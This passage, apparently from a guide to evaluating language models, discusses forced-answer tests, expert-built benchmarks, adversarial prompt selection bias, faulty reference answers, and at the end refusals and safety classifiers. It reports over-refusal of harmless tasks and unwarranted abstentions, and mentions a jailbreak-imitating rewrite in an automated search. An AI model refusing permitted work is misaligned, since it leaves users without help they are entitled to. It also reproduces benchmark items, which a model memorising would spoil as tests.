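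The comparison in the table also changes two things at once, because the runs without the order had no system prompt. This probably doesn't matter much, since even a threatening system prompt had little effect by itself.

Kumar describes the two Claude models as immune and credits Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model against written principles. But Sonnet lost 20 points and Haiku 14 on the ambiguous requests, which barely affect the overall score because there are so few. Testing only two models from one company also can't establish which part of their training made the difference. Reasoning wasn't enough to prevent losses, since all three of the study's reasoning models lost accuracy, though none was tested with reasoning both on and off.

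### When the tester causes the invention

The experiment measures which of two conflicting demands a model puts first. The model has to choose a letter and may not say that information is missing. If it chooses one, Kumar's scoring counts an invented answer, but if it abstains, it disobeys the user. A guess therefore doesn't show that the model failed to notice the missing information, just as a student who has to answer every exam question will guess even when they know they don't have the answer.

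Kumar replies that real products contain instructions like this, such as "always provide an answer" in a system that searches documents. The paper doesn't count how many do, but the claim is plausible. A customer who gets a made-up answer hardly cares whether the model or the system prompt was at fault. So the study is a useful warning for people who write such instructions, but much weaker evidence that the models can't recognise a missing fact. The runs without the instruction suggest that DeepSeek V4 Pro recognised it every time. In Eliav's tests with the Book of Veyra, where the models were free to decline, they invented no missing facts either.

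Contradictions raise a similar problem, because a model may notice one and not mention it. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet detected conflicts between constraints well, with F1 scores (which penalise both missed conflicts and false alarms) of 91.5 and 87.3 percent. Yet models rarely told the user about a conflict or asked how to resolve it. To find out whether a model noticed a conflict, a tester has to ask it to report any it finds.

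### Wording that lets a model abstain

Suppose the gardener's letter has no date, and the tester wants to see whether the model will make one up. An unfair prompt would say "Reply with the date on which her notice ends and nothing else." It never forbids the model to abstain, but it leaves no room to do so. A fair version could be:

> Using only the documents below, give the date the member's notice ends. If the documents do not settle the date, write "cannot be determined" and name the fact that is missing or in dispute. If this message misstates a club rule, say so and use the correct rule.

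This wording hints that something may be wrong, so the tester should use it in every version of the task, including those where nothing is:

| Version | What the prompt contains | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | A letter dated 3 March | 2 April |
| Mild flaw | An undated letter, and minutes that give its date as 3 March | 2 April |
| Missing fact | An undated letter, and no other record of its date | Cannot be determined: the date of the letter is missing |
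| Contradiction | An undated letter, minutes that date it 3 March, and a register that dates it 5 March | Cannot be determined: the date of the letter is in dispute |
| False premise | A letter dated 3 March, and a request that mentions "her sixty days' notice" | The notice period is thirty days, so 2 April |

A model that always abstains fails the complete version, and one that always answers fails the version with the missing fact. The version with the mild flaw exposes models that abstain over minor problems, as GPT-4o often did in RefusalBench. Each abstention needs two criteria, one for abstaining and one for naming the right fact, because a model can abstain without naming the right fact.

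The tester can then run the same five versions without the sentence about "cannot be determined", while still not forbidding abstention. This is closer to how most people write prompts. If the model abstains correctly only when the prompt invites it to, it can recognise the gap but doesn't point it out without being asked. If it invents a date even when invited to abstain, the error can't be blamed on the wording.

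## Test sets built by experts from long documents and many rules

Most of the experiments described so far changed one thing at a time. Experts have also written test sets that combine long documents, unfamiliar rules, many requirements and a detailed rubric. These sets measure how often a model gets a whole realistic task right, but failures are harder to explain.

CL-bench (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), published in February, gives a model invented or obscure knowledge and tests whether the model can apply it. CL-bench Life (Dou, Shen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the specialist documents with everyday ones such as group chats and bank statements. AdvancedIF (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes a single-turn part in which each message contains at least six instructions. GIM (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) contains problems that need only common knowledge but several kinds of reasoning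 at once. It appeared in May, and the figures here come from its August revision.

| Set | Tasks | Average length of the material | Criteria per task | Best strict pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CL-bench | 1,899 | 10,400 tokens | 16.6 | 23.7% (GPT-5.1) |
| CL-bench Life | 405 | 19,400 tokens | 13.2 | 19.3% (GPT-5.4) |
| AdvancedIF, single-turn part | 402 | No figure given | 7.4 | 86.9% (GPT-5) |
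| GIM | 820 | No figure given | 6 (median) | About 39% |

GIM's figure is stricter than the others because it counts only the problems on which a model got full marks in every run. GIM's median of six covers the 528 problems that have a rubric, and the other 292 have a single exact answer.

People wrote all four sets, and this took a long time. On average, each CL-bench context and its tasks took about 20 hours, each CL-bench Life context and its tasks took 13, and each GIM problem took 11.

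### Rules the model has never seen

CL-bench gave its experts three ways to stop a model from answering from memory. They could invent material, such as the legal system of a fictional country, alter real material, for example by changing a scientific definition, or use something very new or obscure, such as the manual for a newly released product. The method worked, since a model given the tasks without the documents solved fewer than 1 percent of them.

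With the documents, the ten models, all from 2025, solved 17.2 percent on average. GPT-5.1 came first, but turning its reasoning effort from low to high raised its score only from 21.2 to 23.7 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 came second with 21.1 percent, and the other eight models scored between about 13 and 18 percent. GPT-5.2 was among those eight with 18.1 percent, lower than GPT-5.1, the model it succeeded.

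Models were better at finding and applying an explicit rule than at judging a case. Every model solved more than 29 percent of the tasks on laws and regulations, and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40 percent. Legal advice tasks, which require weighing evidence and deciding how principles apply, were much harder, and Qwen 3 Max scored more than 25 percentage points lower on them. Scores were lowest, at about 12 percent on average, when the model had to discover a pattern in data or work inside a simulated environment.

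In one task, Gemini 3 Pro got the difficult part right and still failed. The documents describe the software for a fleet of delivery drones. The user wants an urgent delivery in gusting wind and tells the model to bypass the safety checks with a command that doesn't exist. The system prompt requires the model to turn down unsafe requests and offer a safe alternative that uses only documented commands. Gemini 3 Pro correctly rejected the invented command, but its alternative left out the mandatory request for airspace clearance and didn't fill in the drone's number or the destination. The answer met two of the four criteria.

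Many failed answers had several faults. Among GPT-5.1's failures, 55 percent ignored something in the documents, 62 percent misused something in them and 35 percent broke a format rule. Dou and colleagues classed another 1.4 percent as refusals, but most of these were abstentions on the mistaken ground that there wasn't enough information.

CL-bench's headline scores cover both single-turn and multi-turn tasks. The multi-turn tasks, which make up 51.1 percent of the total, come in sequences and depend on the solutions to earlier tasks.

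### Everyday records

In CL-bench Life, 59.8 percent of the tasks also include earlier turns, but these are part of the supplied material and the model writes only one graded answer, which makes the benchmark somewhat closer to a single-turn test. The models tested are also newer. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 17.0 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 16.9 percent, both behind GPT-5.4, and the average of ten models was 13.8 percent.

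In one task, a user who has lost income because of an injury supplies four months of bank statements and asks which recurring expense is hurting her savings most, with a total for each month. GPT-5.4 correctly picked convenience stores but got every monthly total wrong, partly because it counted withdrawals from cash machines in the stores as purchases. The annotators had foreseen this reading and listed the totals it would produce, but GPT-5.4's totals didn't match those either. It also speculated about her habits, although she had told it to stick to the documents.

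Group chats cause a different kind of error. In one of them, three people answer questions about recipes and gardening. Gemini 3.1 Pro mistook Alice, who had set up the channel and written its rules, for the boss. It treated Clara, who made the final decisions, as Alice's subordinate and got the rest of the reporting lines wrong. Mistakes about who had authority were the most common error in this type of task. A tester could use the same idea in the gardening club by having one member run the mailing list while another approves refunds.

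In CL-bench, models scored lower as inputs got longer. The paper describes its top length range as over 120,000 tokens, which is hard to reconcile with the 65,000-token maximum in its own statistics. In CL-bench Life, by contrast, GPT-5.4 with reasoning did best on material of more than 32,000 tokens, solving 23.1 percent of those tasks. Like other comparisons of documents at their natural length, neither isolates the effect of length.

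GPT-5.4's misses on *CL-bench Life* seem to cluster in certain answers. If each task had 13 criteria and misses were independent, a model with 19.3 percent flawless answers would meet about 88 percent of individual criteria. Nearly all its answers would then meet at least 60 percent of their criteria, but GPT-5.4 did so on only about 77 percent of tasks. One misreading near the start could cause several misses, just as a wrong end date makes both the gardener's charge and her refund wrong.

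### Long checklists or hard material

AdvancedIF looks far easier than CL-bench, but it also has fewer criteria per task, so some of the difference is arithmetic. GPT-5's 86.9 percent over 7.44 criteria implies that it met about 98.1 percent of them individually. At the same rate, it would write flawless answers to about 73 percent of tasks with 16.6 criteria:

$$0.869^{16.6/7.44} \approx 0.73$$

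GPT-5.1 scored 23.7 percent on CL-bench. The comparison is rough, because the models and graders differ and the number of criteria varies from task to task. But the gap is too large for a longer checklist to be the main reason. CL-bench is probably hard because it requires understanding and applying the documents.

AdvancedIF (He et al.) tests instruction following and is designed to avoid overlap with other skills such as factual accuracy. Experts hired through Surge, a company that supplies training and test data, wrote prompts about tone, format, length, spelling, forbidden content and conditions. The test set includes only prompts on which a model had failed. Even so, Gemini 3 Pro met every criterion on 83.4 percent of the single-turn prompts, and Claude 4 Sonnet on 75.9 percent. GPT-5's score fell to 73.9 percent when it had to carry instructions through a conversation, and to 72.8 percent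 when the instructions were in the system prompt.

In an example from the paper, the model must write an invitation to a child's dragon-themed birthday party. The example illustrates a training method, so it may not belong to the test set. The invitation's first paragraph must have around 50 words, "dragon" must be in capitals everywhere after that, and the invitation must end with a riddle whose answer is how to reply. It must also list the date, time and place, which the prompt doesn't give, so the model has to make them up or leave blanks. In a test based on documents, an invented date would be a serious error, so a tester who borrows such prompts should say which facts the model may invent.

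GIM's results also suggest that format rules alone are now among the easier demands in a prompt. Problems about formatting and constraints were at the easy end of its difficulty scale, while those about ordering, space and several linked steps were at the hard end. But Patel and colleagues point out that their categories exaggerate this difference, because they usually classify hard problems that mix constraints with logic or calculation as logic or calculation.

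### Short problems with a catch

A test can be hard without long documents. Many GIM problems are only a few sentences long, and the difficulty comes from a detail that changes the usual answer.

One of them is a variant of the puzzle in which a farmer must take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river. You weigh 60 kg and the raft holds 70 kg. The wolf and the goat weigh 10 kg each, the cabbage and a dove weigh 1 kg each, and holding the dove gives 5 kg of lift. As usual, you can't leave the goat alone with the cabbage or the wolf. What is the fewest crossings you need?

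The classic version takes seven, because the boat holds only one item besides the farmer. Here the weights allow a shorter route:

1. Take the goat across. You and the goat weigh exactly 70 kg.
2. Return alone.
3. Take the wolf, the cabbage and the dove. Together with you they weigh 72 kg, or 67 after the lift.

Taking everything in one crossing would mean a load of 77 kg even with the dove's help, and two crossings would leave you back where you started, so the answer is three crossings. The rubric's four criteria are ruling out one crossing, ruling out two, showing the route and giving the number. Four leading models averaged 0.796 out of 1, which makes this one of the easier examples in the paper.

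The second problem involves no calculation. A historian provides a letter from a New York law firm, dated 4 October 1955, and asks in which building and on what day the meeting it mentions took place. The letter gives enough detail for an easy answer, "next Tuesday" at the firm's offices, with a Broadway address in the letterhead, but that address includes the ZIP code 10271, and the United States didn't introduce ZIP codes until 1963. An answer should point this out, say that the letter probably isn't authentic, and warn that the historian can't rely on the meeting having happened. The same four models averaged 0.482.

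This is a false-premise test with no hint that something may be wrong. Unlike CL-bench, it also depends on outside knowledge, so a model could fail because it lacks the date ZIP codes began or because it doesn't check. Asking for that date separately would distinguish the two. Patel and colleagues say the correct response is to flag the problem instead of answering as asked, but their criteria don't forbid an answer. A model that gave the address and the day, and then explained why the letter looks like a forgery, could get full marks. That seems right, because the historian would have everything she needs.

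Other examples are easier to dispute. One asks for an explanation of a theorem "in exactly 100 words at five levels", from child to expert. The rubric requires 100 words at each level, but the prompt could also mean 100 words in total. The four models averaged 0.312. They averaged 0.100, the lowest such average quoted here, on a message about a chemistry experiment. The recipient turned down a PhD in the same subject to become a coal miner, and the rubric penalises answers that explain the basics to him or compare the problem to mining. A thoughtful person might well include some brief explanation for a friend who had left the field. All GIM problems went through two rounds of review to catch other valid readings, so even careful review can miss them.

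### Starting from the answer

Experts are expensive, and a tester who needs many multi-document problems may want to generate them. CHASE, a method from 2025, does this with language models. It scatters the parts of a known answer over several documents and adds others that look relevant but are wrong for the question. The gardening club could use the same approach:

1. Choose a question and its answer. What must a member do before giving up a plot? She must clear the shed, return the key and pay the water bill.
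2. Put each part in a different document, surrounded by other material. The shed goes in the rules, the key in a newsletter and the water bill in the minutes of a meeting.
3. Add documents that answer a neighbouring question, such as what a member must do before swapping plots or lending one to a friend.

The reference answer then exists before any of the documents, and each part of it becomes a criterion. If a model finds only two of the three parts, or adds a rule about swaps, the error is easy to identify.

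The main risk is in the third step. A document about swapping plots might say that the member "gives up" her old one, and then its rules would arguably apply too, making the answer in the rubric incomplete. Somebody therefore has to read all the finished documents together with the question. A second language model could help, but it may miss the same problems as the first.

### Contrived prompts and real work

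Failures on trick puzzles, such as one about crossing a river with a dove for lift, may not show how well a model does real work. A model might do badly on these puzzles and still be good at applying a company's rules.

HANDBOOK.md, a benchmark from July 2026, comes closer to that kind of work. In each of its 65 tasks, a model uses software tools and must follow a handbook of 20 to 124 pages. The best strict pass rate was 36.2 percent, so even strong models often break at least one requirement when the rules are long and the setting is practical. With only 65 tasks, the margin of error on that rate could be as much as 12 percentage points in either direction.

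This answers the strongest version of the objection, that models only fail on prompts someone has made artificially awkward. It doesn't show that failing the river puzzle predicts failing at office work. To show that, researchers would have to give the same models both kinds of task and check whether the models that do well on one kind also do well on the other. Patel and colleagues criticise abstract puzzle benchmarks because nobody has shown that scores on them predict usefulness, and GIM needs the same evidence.

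Results on tasks with tools are also only partial evidence about single-turn answers. A wrong tool call can ruin the result even if the model understood the rules, as in CCR-Bench's workflows. The model may also search the handbook, read only some pages and break a rule it never saw, whereas a single-turn prompt would contain the whole handbook. But tools can make a task easier too, since a model that can run a program doesn't have to add up figures or count words itself. A pass rate of 36 percent with tools could therefore correspond to a higher or lower rate without them.

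For single-turn tests, CL-bench Life is probably the better reply. Its questions about bank statements and group chats resemble things people really ask, the model gets all the material at once, and the best strict pass rate is even lower. How much a failure matters to a user depends on which criteria the model missed. Wrong monthly totals would make the answer about the bank statements useless, but the unwanted comment about her habits would be a small annoyance.

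### Can a competent person do it?

A low score shows that a task is beyond current models only if the task can be done and the rubric is correct. If a third of the tasks in a set lacked a necessary fact or had a disputed criterion, no model could score much above 67 percent, and the set would seem harder than it is.

GPT-5.4's score on CL-bench Life fell from 19.3 to 1.7 percent when the documents were removed. This shows that the documents are necessary to solve the tasks, but not that they are sufficient. Better evidence is a model meeting all of a task's criteria in at least one attempt, because the task must then be solvable unless the grader made a mistake. For the tasks that no model solves, the only evidence that they can be solved is the judgment of the people who wrote and reviewed them.

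The four sets provide different kinds of evidence:

| Set | Evidence that people can do the tasks |
|---|---|
| CL-bench | Several rounds of expert review, but no human baseline |
| CL-bench Life | Several rounds of inspection on samples of the tasks |
| AdvancedIF | Several rounds of human review of each rubric |
| GIM | Two rounds of review of each problem, and a trial with 246 people who could use AI |

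Dou and colleagues say CL-bench has no human baseline because the experts who wrote the material already know the answers, and other people may lack the background to follow it. They suggest giving novices time to study the documents. This would be fair but slow, since an average prompt is 10,400 tokens long and takes more than half an hour just to read.

GIM comes closest to testing people. Each participant got 20 problems and five hours, and could use any tool, including a language model. To compare people who saw 20 problems with models that saw all 820, Patel and colleagues fitted a statistical model that estimates ability and difficulty together:

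$$y = a(\theta - b) + \gamma + \varepsilon$$

Here *y* is a transformed score on one problem, *θ* is the ability of the person or model, and *b* is the problem's difficulty. *a* is how sharply the problem separates strong from weak performers, *γ* is the leniency of the judge model, and *ε* is noise. The best model had a *θ* of about 1.63. The average participant had 0.13, near the middle of the models, and the top 15 participants together had 1.73.

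That last figure probably overstates how well the top 15 participants can do, because Patel and colleagues picked them by their scores in the same trial. Each had answered only about 15 problems, so some were probably just lucky. Participants could also copy a model's answer, so the trial doesn't show what a person can do alone. The trial, which the researchers call a pilot, suggests that people can reach answers to many of the problems with help, but it doesn't establish this for each problem.

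So none of the four sets shows that a competent person working alone can do the tasks. CL-bench, CL-bench Life and AdvancedIF show that models fail by the standards of careful reviewers. For comparison, Patel and colleagues cite GAIA, a 2023 benchmark of conceptually simple questions that need several steps. People scored 92 percent on it and GPT-4 with plugins scored 15 percent, so it is much harder to blame the questions for the model's low score.

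A tester with one prompt can do better than most of these sets with little effort, by giving the same prompt and documents to someone who hasn't seen the reference answer, allowing enough time and no AI, and grading the result with the same rubric. For the gardener's letter, a careful volunteer might count 3 March as the first of the thirty days and end the notice on 1 April instead of 2 April. If the club's rules don't say when the notice starts, that answer is defensible, and the prompt needs another sentence before the tester gives it to any model.

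## Prompts kept because a model failed on them

A comparison can be unfair even on a sound task if the tester chose the task because a model had failed on it, as happened with AdvancedIF's test set. Many people who collect errors draft a prompt, run the target model and check the answer. If the answer is right, they add a document or a rule, or change the wording, and run the model again. When the model fails, they keep that version and throw the earlier ones away.

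Keeping prompts because a model failed on them is called adversarial selection. It is an efficient way to find errors, but it causes problems when someone uses the kept prompts to estimate how often the model fails or to show that another model is better.

### Two equal models and forty failures

Suppose two equally good models, A and B, each fail on 20 percent of prompts, at random and independently of each other. A tester writes 200 prompts, runs A once on each, and keeps the 40 on which it failed. B then gets about 32 of those 40 right.

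Model A scored 0 to model B's 32 only because the tester removed every prompt A had passed. If the tester runs A again on the same 40 prompts, it also gets about 32 right.

Revising a prompt many times adds to the problem. Even if the revisions make no difference at all, a model that fails with probability *p* on each run will fail at least once in *n* runs with probability

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

A model that fails on a prompt 20 percent of the time has a 67 percent chance of failing at least once in five runs and a 99.9 percent chance in 30. Even with a failure rate of 5 percent, the chance of at least one failure in 30 runs is 79 percent. A tester who revises the prompt between runs will probably attribute the failure to the last revision, even though repeated runs were enough to produce it.

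### When some prompts really are harder

Real prompts differ in difficulty, which makes the kept set more useful. Suppose models A and B both fail 60 percent of the time on 40 of the 200 prompts and 10 percent of the time on the other 160. Each still fails 20 percent overall. A's first run produces about 24 failures on hard prompts and 16 on easy ones. On a fresh run of those 40 failed prompts, either model should get about 24 right, compared with 32 on 40 typical prompts. The kept prompts are therefore harder than average, though A's original score of zero on them exaggerates how hard they are.

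In general, let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the two models' chances of failing on a given prompt, with averages $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ over all the prompts. If the tester keeps the prompts on which A failed, and the fresh runs are independent of the first, the expected failure rates are

$$\text{A: } \mu_A + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_A)}{\mu_A} \qquad\qquad \text{B: } \mu_B + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(p_A, p_B)}{\mu_A}$$

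A's failure rate depends on how much difficulty varies across prompts, and B's depends on the extent to which the same prompts are difficult for both models. In the example, the variance and covariance are both 0.04, so both models fail 40 percent of the time.

The formulas give different answers when the models have different weaknesses. In the extreme case, A and B each always fail the same 40 prompts, and eight prompts are on both lists. However often the tester reruns the 40 prompts that A fails, A will score zero and B will score 32, even though the models are equally good over all 200 prompts. Fresh runs remove the effect of bad luck, but not the bias from choosing prompts that one model failed.

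### One filter, eighteen models

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) examines how much 18 language models, including versions of BERT and RoBERTa, share their weaknesses. These models are much smaller than today's chat models, and they choose a label instead of writing an answer.

The team started from four existing test sets. Two tested natural language inference (NLI), in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The other two had multiple-choice questions that required common sense. The team then used a filtering method called AFLite to pick out the hard questions. AFLite trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the data, using one model's internal representation of each question as input. It discards the questions that most of these classifiers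 get right, and repeats this until few are left to discard.

Filtering made the questions harder for almost every model. On one of the NLI sets, most models scored between 80 and 90 percent before filtering. After Phang and colleagues filtered it with their strongest model, none scored above 45 percent, compared with about 33 percent for guessing.

The ranking also changed with the choice of filter. Part of the change is noise, because when all the scores lie between 35 and 45 percent, a few answers can move a model several places. But all except the weakest models dropped several places when they shared a pretrained base with the filter, and none rose. The filtering version and the tested version came from separate training runs, so one unlucky run can't explain the drop. Models from the same base seem to share weaknesses that other models don't have.

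Five people had labelled each question in the NLI sets. The stronger the model used to filter the questions, the less the labellers agreed on those that remained. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the remaining questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

Most testers write their own prompts instead of filtering a finished set, which is closer to how the 2020 dataset Adversarial NLI was built. People wrote examples while a model labelled them, and tried to make the model fail. The model was BERT-Large in the first round and RoBERTa-Large in the second and third, each time trained on data from the earlier rounds.

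When Phang and colleagues tested models on the resulting dataset, about half scored at chance on the first round, and most did on the other two. RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance on the rounds written to fool it. Difficulty alone can't easily explain a score below chance, because a model guessing at random would still get about a third right.

This is suggestive, but Phang and colleagues drew no strong conclusions about human-written sets. Such sets are expensive, so there were few to study, and only two of the tested models, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large, had served as opponents. Neither was among the strongest of the 18 models, and the strongest models had distorted the rankings most when used as filters. The researchers advise testing a wide range of models and never measuring a set's difficulty with the model that helped select it.

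### Several filters at once

One remedy is to require several models to fail. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) did this for a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult academic questions. The project offered $500,000 in prizes and received contributions from nearly 1,000 specialists. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 all had to answer an exact-answer question incorrectly, and o1-mini and o1-preview also had to fail if the question was text-only. A multiple-choice question could pass even if one model answered it correctly, since that model might have guessed. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to expert review.

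The researchers then tested eight models on the finished set, including four of the filters:

| Model | Used as a filter? | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7 |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6 |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text-only questions) | No | 8.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort (text-only questions) | No | 13.4 |

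The models used as filters scored above zero on a fresh run, as model A did in the example. Phan and colleagues attribute this to random variation and lucky guesses, and warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. But the scores stayed low, so the questions really were hard for these models.

The four models that had no part in the filtering also failed on between 87 and 97 percent of the questions. The table doesn't show whether the models used for filtering scored lower because of it. o3-mini did better than o1, for example, but it may simply be better at such questions.

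### Wrong reference answers

If a prompt's reference answer is wrong, the apparent failure will repeat across models, because every model that answers correctly will be marked wrong. If the tester had miscounted the gardener's notice and put 3 April in the rubric, every model that correctly wrote 2 April would have failed, and the prompt would have seemed very good at exposing errors.

Keeping only the questions a model fails on raises the share with wrong reference answers. Suppose 20 of 1,000 draft questions have a wrong reference answer, and a model answers 90 percent of the other 980 correctly. It fails on 98 of those and appears to fail on all 20 faulty ones, so 17 percent of the kept questions are faulty, up from 2 percent of the drafts. If the model instead answers 98 percent of the 980 correctly, about half of the kept questions are faulty, so checking reference answers matters more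 as models improve.

Humanity's Last Exam was vulnerable to this because its reviewers didn't have to verify a full solution if that would take more than five minutes. The organisers later had experts check samples of 200 questions and, after a round of corrections, estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4 percent of the answers in the public set. FutureHouse, a research organisation, had claimed that about 30 percent of the chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. Phan and colleagues checked a sample of biology, chemistry and health questions and found disagreement on about 18 percent, or 25 percent if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question. Part of the dispute is therefore about how many experts must disagree before an answer counts as wrong.

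In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, corrected 1,143, and marked 689 as uncertain. The 73 percent they corrected or marked as uncertain did not all have wrong answers. The faults ranged from notation to missing assumptions to incorrect answers, and some uncertain questions needed an expert the team didn't have.

Even so, eight recent models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average with the revised set, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose original wording or answer had been wrong. Zhai and colleagues used models' answers as evidence when looking for faults and proposing repairs. This could have biased the corrections towards what models tend to say, although human experts made the final decisions.

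Making a question harder can also make it faulty. *VeRA* (2026) describes a method for generating new versions of maths problems. In an expert audit, all 220 ordinary new versions passed. Of 2,299 versions made deliberately harder, 1,733 passed at first and another 454 passed after repairs. A tester who adds conditions to a prompt should therefore work out the reference answer again after every revision.

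### Filters from outside the ranking

Another remedy is to select questions using models that won't appear in the results. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) did this in *The FACTS Leaderboard* for Parametric, one of the four parts of Google's test of factual accuracy. Parametric has 2,104 questions that models must answer from memory. The researchers ran five open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and kept only the questions that all five got wrong. None of the five is in the published ranking, and three people checked each question and answer.

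This avoids selecting prompts because a ranked model failed on them, whether by chance or because of a real weakness. It can't guarantee neutrality, since a ranked model that resembles one of the five may share its weaknesses.

Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the answers using a search tool, and the researchers kept only questions for which it had found a supporting Wikipedia page, so questions it couldn't research were unlikely to be included. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on this part, at 76.4 and 63.2 percent. They may know more facts, or the selection may have favored them. Draft answers from an independent source would have removed this doubt.

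The Search part, which tests answers found on the web, used a different procedure. The people who wrote one group of questions checked that Gemini 1.5 couldn't answer them even with search. For another group, the researchers discarded any question that Gemini could answer with search. Finally, they removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly without search.

Gemini 2.5 Flash then came last of 15 models on Search, with 60.0 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came third from last. The same two models scored highest on the part about answering from supplied documents, whose description mentions no such filter. This pattern is consistent with a selection penalty but doesn't prove there was one. The two models may just be worse at using a search tool, and Gemini 3 Pro, from the same family, came first on Search.

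### Rewriting the question or the checklist

*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 413 business tasks written by 47 specialists in European markets. Each task has a checklist of five to ten items. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered each draft task, and a Gemini Flash model graded the answer against the checklist. A task could enter the benchmark only if Haiku met no more than 60 percent of its checklist on average over five passes. Grading with another company's model guards against a model's preference for its own answers, but it doesn't prevent the tasks from being especially hard for Claude models.

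Averaging over five passes is better than keeping a task after a single failure, because one unlucky answer has less effect. But authors needed about 30 attempts per task to get below the limit, so luck could still have had a large effect on which tasks qualified. In the final set, 176 tasks scored between 50 and 60 percent, just under the limit, as one would expect if authors stopped as soon as a task qualified.

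Authors could also rewrite the checklist instead of the question, so they could get a task accepted by adding an item that Haiku had left out, whether or not a good answer needs it. A separate automatic check rejected questions that gave away their checklist items. That check is sensible in itself, but together with the limit it rewards authors for requiring things that the question never asks for.

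The human results don't remove this worry. Expert answers to 33 of the tasks met the benchmark's pass mark 92.4 percent of the time, while the best model, Fable 5, managed 56.9 percent on the full set. But the experts had also written the questions and checklists, so they knew what the checklists contained.

Arnal and colleagues ranked six models, not including Haiku. Two were from Anthropic, which also makes Haiku, and one of these, Fable 5, still came first. On the hardest 100 tasks, Fable 5 fell to second. The drop could reflect weaknesses it shares with Haiku, but it could equally be chance or a real difference on harder tasks.

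### Automated search

A program can also do the hunting. Khandelwal (2026), in *AdversaBench*, starts from 45 seed prompts, with 15 each for reasoning, following instructions and using tools. One language model rewrites a seed, for instance by rephrasing it or adding a misleading detail or a conflicting requirement. The target model answers, and three judge models decide whether it failed. A fourth settles disagreements. If the answer passes, the program tries again, up to five times. (One type of rewrite imitates a jailbreak, which a test for ordinary errors should leave out.)

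The target, Llama 3.1 8B, failed on all 45 seeds. This is no surprise, because Khandelwal chose a weak target on purpose and counted a seed as failed if the model failed on any of up to five versions of it. The paper gives no failure rate for the original seeds, so the result can't show how much the rewriting raised the failure rate.

The number of rewrites needed is more informative:

| Type of task | Seeds that failed | Average rewrites needed | Seeds on which the judges disagreed |
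|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 15 of 15 | 1.1 | 0 of 15 |
| Using tools | 15 of 15 | 1.1 | 2 of 15 |
| Following instructions | 15 of 15 | 2.4 | 5 of 15 |

The first rewrite was enough for about 90 percent of the reasoning and tool prompts but only 40 percent of the instruction prompts. These percentages seem to come from an earlier pilot with 30 seeds, because the text gives the counts as nine in ten and four in ten.

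Some of the failures are doubtful. One seed combines a request for a summary in exactly three sentences with a request for a detailed explanation. The rewrite made the conflict more explicit, and the target wrote several paragraphs. Two judges failed the response, one passed it, and the fourth confirmed the failure. But someone who asks for both might well prefer the longer answer.

The description of correct behaviour was written for the seed prompt and stays fixed while the prompt changes. If a rewrite adds a conflicting requirement, that description may no longer be right. A person should check it against every rewritten prompt, especially when a program has produced hundreds.

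Khandelwal also tested whether the failures carried over to a larger model, and reports that they did for "a substantial fraction" of 15 prompts, but doesn't give the number. The larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, belongs to the same family as the target, wrote many of the rewrites, and served as one of the judges. This is very weak evidence that such failures are general. Humanity's Last Exam provides much better evidence, at least for academic questions, because it tested models from several companies and published the scores.

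### Rules for a fair comparison

The first rule is to discard the answers that got a prompt selected and collect new ones from every model, including the target, under the same settings. Several runs per prompt are better than one.

Rerunning the prompts doesn't correct a set built around one model's weaknesses, so the next rule is to search equally hard against each model. Every model should get the same drafts, the same kinds of revision and the same maximum number of attempts. In the extreme example, where A and B each always fail on their own 40 prompts, pooling both sets gives 72 different prompts because eight overlap. Each model then scores 32 out of 72, which correctly shows them as equal. But a third model, C, that fails on its own 20 percent of prompts, unrelated to the others, would score about 58 just because nobody had searched against it, so a pooled set can fairly compare only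 the models included in the search.

The best protection is a held-out set that no model has influenced. Suppose the search for failures suggests that a model follows the gardening club's 2023 rules whenever they appear after the 2025 ones. To test this, the tester can write 30 new prompts that put old rules after new ones, using other clubs and other rules, and have someone check the reference answers. The tester runs models only after that check and counts every prompt, whether or not a model fails on it.

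Humanity's Last Exam and FACTS keep some questions private, which can reveal that a model has trained on the public ones. But if the private questions went through the same filter, they have the same selection bias.

Finally, the tester should publish the discarded prompts, or at least say how many there were. The kept prompts alone don't show how common a problem is, because 40 failures could come from 200 prompts or from 20,000. EuroExec averaged about 30 attempts per task, which implies roughly 12,000 attempts for 413 tasks.

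The most useful discarded prompt is often the last version that the model passed. If the kept version adds only one sentence, the tester can run each version ten times. If the model failed twice on each, that would suggest that the added sentence did nothing. If it never failed on the old version but failed eight times on the new one, that would be good evidence that the sentence causes the error.

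## Refusals and substituted answers in deployed systems

A fair comparison requires every model to answer every prompt. Some of the newest models don't, because they may decline a harmless task or a different model may answer in their place. A score sheet that records only right and wrong answers doesn't show when either has happened.

### Two sources of refusal

Developers train their models to decline certain requests, and a model can mistakenly decline a harmless one. Some deployed systems also have safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check prompts and answers for dangerous content. A classifier can block a prompt before the model responds.

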